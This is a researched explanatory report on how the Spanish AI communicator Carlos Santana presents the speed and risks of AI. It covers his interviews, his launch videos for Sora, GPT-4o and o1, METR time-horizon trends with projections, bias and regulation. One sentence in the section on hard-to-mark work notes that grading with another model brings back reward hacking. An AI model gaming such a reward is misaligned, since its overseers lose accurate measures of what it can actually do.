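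It also had an advantage over the systems in his video, because a computer could check the finished proof. With a reliable check, thousands of failed attempts don't matter as long as one succeeds. Most questions people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way.

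## How does he present the speed of AI progress and its risks?

Santana says AI advances faster than people expect, himself included. He has said much less on record about its dangers, mostly in one 2022 interview. The evidence on both topics comes from interviews, a lecture and edited videos, not live streams.

### His views in 2022 and 2026

When Jot Down Kids asked him in May 2022 which ability of AI had amazed him most, he chose language. He hadn't expected machines to master it soon. He said that from one year to the next, they went from getting muddled after five words to writing paragraph after paragraph in several languages, more eloquently than many people.

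Santana called conscious AI fairly improbable, though he said he was used to the field surprising him. He thought progress had been spectacular but wasn't leading towards consciousness, which is very different from intelligence. He also asked how anyone would know if a machine were conscious. He was just as cautious about quantum computing, which he said still had a lot to prove and might not speed up AI's algorithms even if it worked.

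In that interview, he predicted that people would control software by telling it what to do, for example by asking a video editor to cut ten seconds, and that they would form closer relationships with voice assistants, as in the film *Her*. Both uses of AI are familiar in 2026. A third prediction, that AI will play a growing part in daily life, is only loosely his because it comes at the end of the answer he let an AI write.

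In the interview that Górriz published on 19 October 2026, Santana said that people are rather bad at predicting the future but good at adapting, and quickly turn a novelty into routine. He thought that people don't really notice how AI is developing or where it is heading. He argued that if the progress of recent years continues over the next few, the world will change enormously. He finds that even the vocabulary ages fast. "Machine learning" now sounds archaic to him, and "big data", which once sounded like the future, now sounds like 2016.

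On 12 November 2026 he gave his lecture in Murcia, titled "El futuro de la IA: más allá del hype" ("The future of AI: beyond the hype"). According to the university's report, he urged the audience to distinguish current promises about AI from its real potential. The report doesn't specify which promises he meant. His advice is compatible with what he told Górriz, since AI can change the world a great deal even if companies oversell particular products.

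### How his launch videos convey speed

All three of his edited launch videos compare the new model with older ones. According to Video Highlight, he compared Sora with Google's Lumiere and earlier video generators. In the GPT-4o video, he explained that OpenAI had previously needed one model to read images and another to draw them. In the o1 video, he compared the model's results in mathematics and programming with those of earlier models.

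These comparisons show viewers how far apart two models are, but the speed of progress also depends on the time between them, which was eighteen months for GPT-4 and the o1 preview. The choice of test matters too. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason, so it was likely to look most impressive in mathematics contests, and a viewer could easily take that jump as typical.

He also treats flaws as temporary. In the o1 video, according to Video Highlight, he said the model's reasoning was still imperfect but its successes gave a glimpse of what was coming. In the Sora video, he went from the model's errors to asking what more data and computing power might do. This assumption has usually been right in recent years, but it doesn't help viewers tell which flaws a bigger model will fix and which need a new approach, as LeCun thought Sora did.

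His third device is to present a launch as one stage of a longer plan. He spoke of OpenAI's second phase in the o1 video and used the phrase "one more piece" in the description of the Sora video. In the description of the GPT-4o video, he wrote that the launch would change the world "un poquito más" ("a little bit more") as the AI revolution advances. The wording is modest, but it still implies that more change is coming.

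### How far can a trend be extended?

For software work, Santana's extrapolation can now be compared with a good measurement, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, calls a model's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model that solves most ten-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and few of the ten-hour ones has a time horizon of one hour. The hours refer to how long the tasks take people, and the model may finish much sooner.

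In March 2025, the best AI models had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. It estimated that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

This supports Santana's claim that people underestimate the pace. Even someone who had extrapolated carefully in early 2025 would probably have guessed too low. METR estimated at the time that the horizon was doubling about every seven months, which would have taken it from one hour to a little over seven hours by November 2026. The real figure was almost four times that, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

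Projections from the same figures depend heavily on the doubling time. An increase from one hour to 27 in twenty months is about 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months, which is slower than METR's own estimate. The table projects growth from 27 hours at all three rates, assuming a 40-hour working week.

| Doubling time | Time horizon in November 2027 | Time horizon in November 2029 |
|---|---|---|
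| 3.6 months | 7 weeks of work | 13 years of work |
| 4.2 months | 5 weeks of work | 5 years of work |
| 7 months | 2 weeks of work | 24 weeks of work |

After one year, the fastest rate gives a result about three times that of the slowest, and after three years, 29 times. Santana's prediction of enormous change is plausible at every rate in the table, so it is fairly safe, but it doesn't help a viewer who wants to know what to expect by 2029.

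METR's trend also covers only the tasks it measures, which are largely software tasks. Santana made a similar point in 2022, when he said that progress in intelligence wasn't bringing machines closer to consciousness. Success half the time is also a low standard. If a project consists of five tasks at the limit of a model's time horizon, one failure ruins it, and failures are independent, the model will complete the project about 3% of the time.

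The trend also depends on people's decisions. In a Carnegie Council podcast, Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argues that people decide what to build and who benefits, so AI isn't something that simply happens to us. If companies spent less or governments intervened, progress would slow even without a technical obstacle. The podcast Santana recorded in November 2025 discussed one such scenario, a possible investment bubble followed by an "AI winter", a period of little funding or interest.

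Santana said in the o1 video that users had taken a while to understand what they could do with ChatGPT, and that he expected the same with o1. This qualifies his later remark that people adapt quickly.

### Work that is hard to mark

According to DaSCI, the podcast episode also discussed how AI must overcome "unverifiable problems", such as software architecture and creative writing, to keep scaling. DaSCI's web page lists this as a topic without attributing the view to anyone, so it could be Santana's, the hosts' or both.

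The worry makes sense, because automatic rewards like those DeepSeek used for R1-Zero need answers that a computer can check. A computer can test whether a program works, but whether the program has a good architecture may only become clear years later, when its owners try to add to it. Short stories are even harder to judge, since good readers disagree about them. Using another model to grade the answers brings back the problem of reward hacking.

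A year after the podcast, METR found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Some of what they learn from checkable tasks may carry over. How fast they are improving on those hard-to-score tasks is much less clear, because the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers and can't simply be applied to architecture or fiction.

AI progress is becoming difficult to measure, even on tasks with checkable answers. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Human working time is a less useful measure once people are no longer ahead, and timing people on tasks that take 27 hours is slow and expensive. Extrapolations now start from a steeper curve than in 2025, but it is less certain what that curve measures.

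### Bias, jobs, regulation and control

Santana's most detailed statement about harm concerns bias. In 2022 he asked readers of Jot Down Kids to imagine an experienced thoracic surgeon saving a patient, and guessed that most of them had pictured a man. AI learns the same bias from data that people produce. His example was Google Translate, which until shortly before then had always translated "doctor" as masculine and "nurse" as feminine, and so helped to perpetuate the bias.

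To prevent this, he recommended designing algorithms neutrally and testing how they affect people. Testing is the better suggestion because, by his own account, the bias comes from the data, so even an unprejudiced designer can build a biased system. He also called ethics fundamental to AI and wanted everyone in the field to accept a well-defined ethical framework.

Searches found no statement from him on job losses, deliberate misuse, loss of human control over AI, or alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), though he may well have discussed them. Górriz says in the introduction to the October interview that it dealt with fears as well as expectations. The headline is optimistic, though, and quotes him as saying that AI will make technology "mucho más amable y accesible" ("much friendlier and more accessible"). The DaSCI podcast included questions about which human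 abilities AI would weaken and whether detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) would be a losing battle.

The summaries of his launch videos don't list any warnings about misuse either. Misuse was relevant to the GPT-4o video, in which he showed OpenAI's Voice Engine cloning a presenter's voice. OpenAI had held that tool back from general release because people could misuse it. The summary mentions only what the tool can do, but it could easily have left out a brief warning, so it is weak evidence that he didn't give one.

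On regulation, the closest source is again the podcast page, where one question is why the European AI Act has become obsolete in the face of generative AI. The Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk. Calling it obsolete goes too far, because legislators added rules for general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT, before they passed the law. Another question on the page is how regulatory uncertainty affects innovation compared with the United States and China. Pompeu Casanovas, a researcher at Spain's national research council, rejects the idea that a country must choose between regulation and innovation. He titled his July 2025 lecture *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación* ("On the false choice between regulation and innovation"). Santana's own position isn't known.

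Jon Hernández, another Spanish AI communicator, talks about danger much more directly than Santana. He started his YouTube channel in 2023 and has more than 800,000 subscribers, an audience close in size to Santana's. *Los riesgos de la IA y el futuro del empleo* (Hadad, 2026) quotes him in the headline as saying that "we are creating a technology that we don't understand". He warned about weak regulation and cybersecurity threats, and said that jobs based on repetitive tasks won't last much longer. The Argentine writer Santiago Bilinkis is similarly alarmed and believes that AI could become one of the greatest risks to humanity, according to *No quisiera estar en el lugar de nuestros hijos* (Aponte, 2026).

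Some of this contrast comes from the interviewers' questions. Hadad began by asking Hernández why leading figures in AI had started to distrust it, while Jot Down Kids asked Santana which programming language a beginner should learn. Hernández also discussed medicine and longer lives, and advised people to learn to use AI. Still, Santana has had plenty of chances to focus on AI's dangers, but in the videos and interviews found in searches, he mostly explains how the technology works.

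### Publicity and explanation

Launch coverage arguably amplifies company publicity. OpenAI wrote on Sora's launch page, available in Romanian as *Crearea unui videoclip din text*, that it was sharing its research early to get feedback and give the public an idea of what was coming. Access was restricted, and *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* noted that few technical details had been released, so anyone who made a video about Sora that week had to rely mainly on clips and claims that OpenAI had selected.

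The Algorithmic Bridge suggested that OpenAI timed the Sora announcement to take attention away from Google's Gemini 1.5, and repeated a rumour that Sora had been ready since the previous March. If OpenAI did plan this, Santana helped by remarking that Sora had overshadowed Google's work.

His title also repeated OpenAI's phrase "world simulator", which the critic Eryk Salvaggio, in *Sora: The Explorer*, considered about as accurate for Sora as for cinema. YouTube gives creators a reason to choose such titles. In *Vídeos para las redes neuronales*, Morillo Najarro (2023) writes that YouTubers deal every day with a recommendation system that determines what happens to their videos, and that many try to work out how to make it favor them.

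The reply is that people who understand a technology are harder to mislead about it. ELLIS Alicante's *A questionable pause in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an opinion piece first published in El País, argues more generally that no society is easier to manipulate than an ignorant one, and calls for education instead of "sensationalistic apocalypticism". Santana's long technical videos provide that kind of education. But the article also urges people to focus on abusive practices and AI companies' accumulated power, and a viewer can learn how a diffusion transformer works without hearing about either.

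Technical explanation can counter publicity by giving viewers a reason to doubt a claim. In the Sora video, Santana reported LeCun's criticism and asked whether a person could interact with the simulated world. Explanation can also make a product sound more impressive, as his comparison of o1 with AlphaGo's tree search probably did. He told viewers that much about o1 was unknown, but an exciting mechanism is easier to remember than a caveat. Searches found no study of what viewers take away from his videos.
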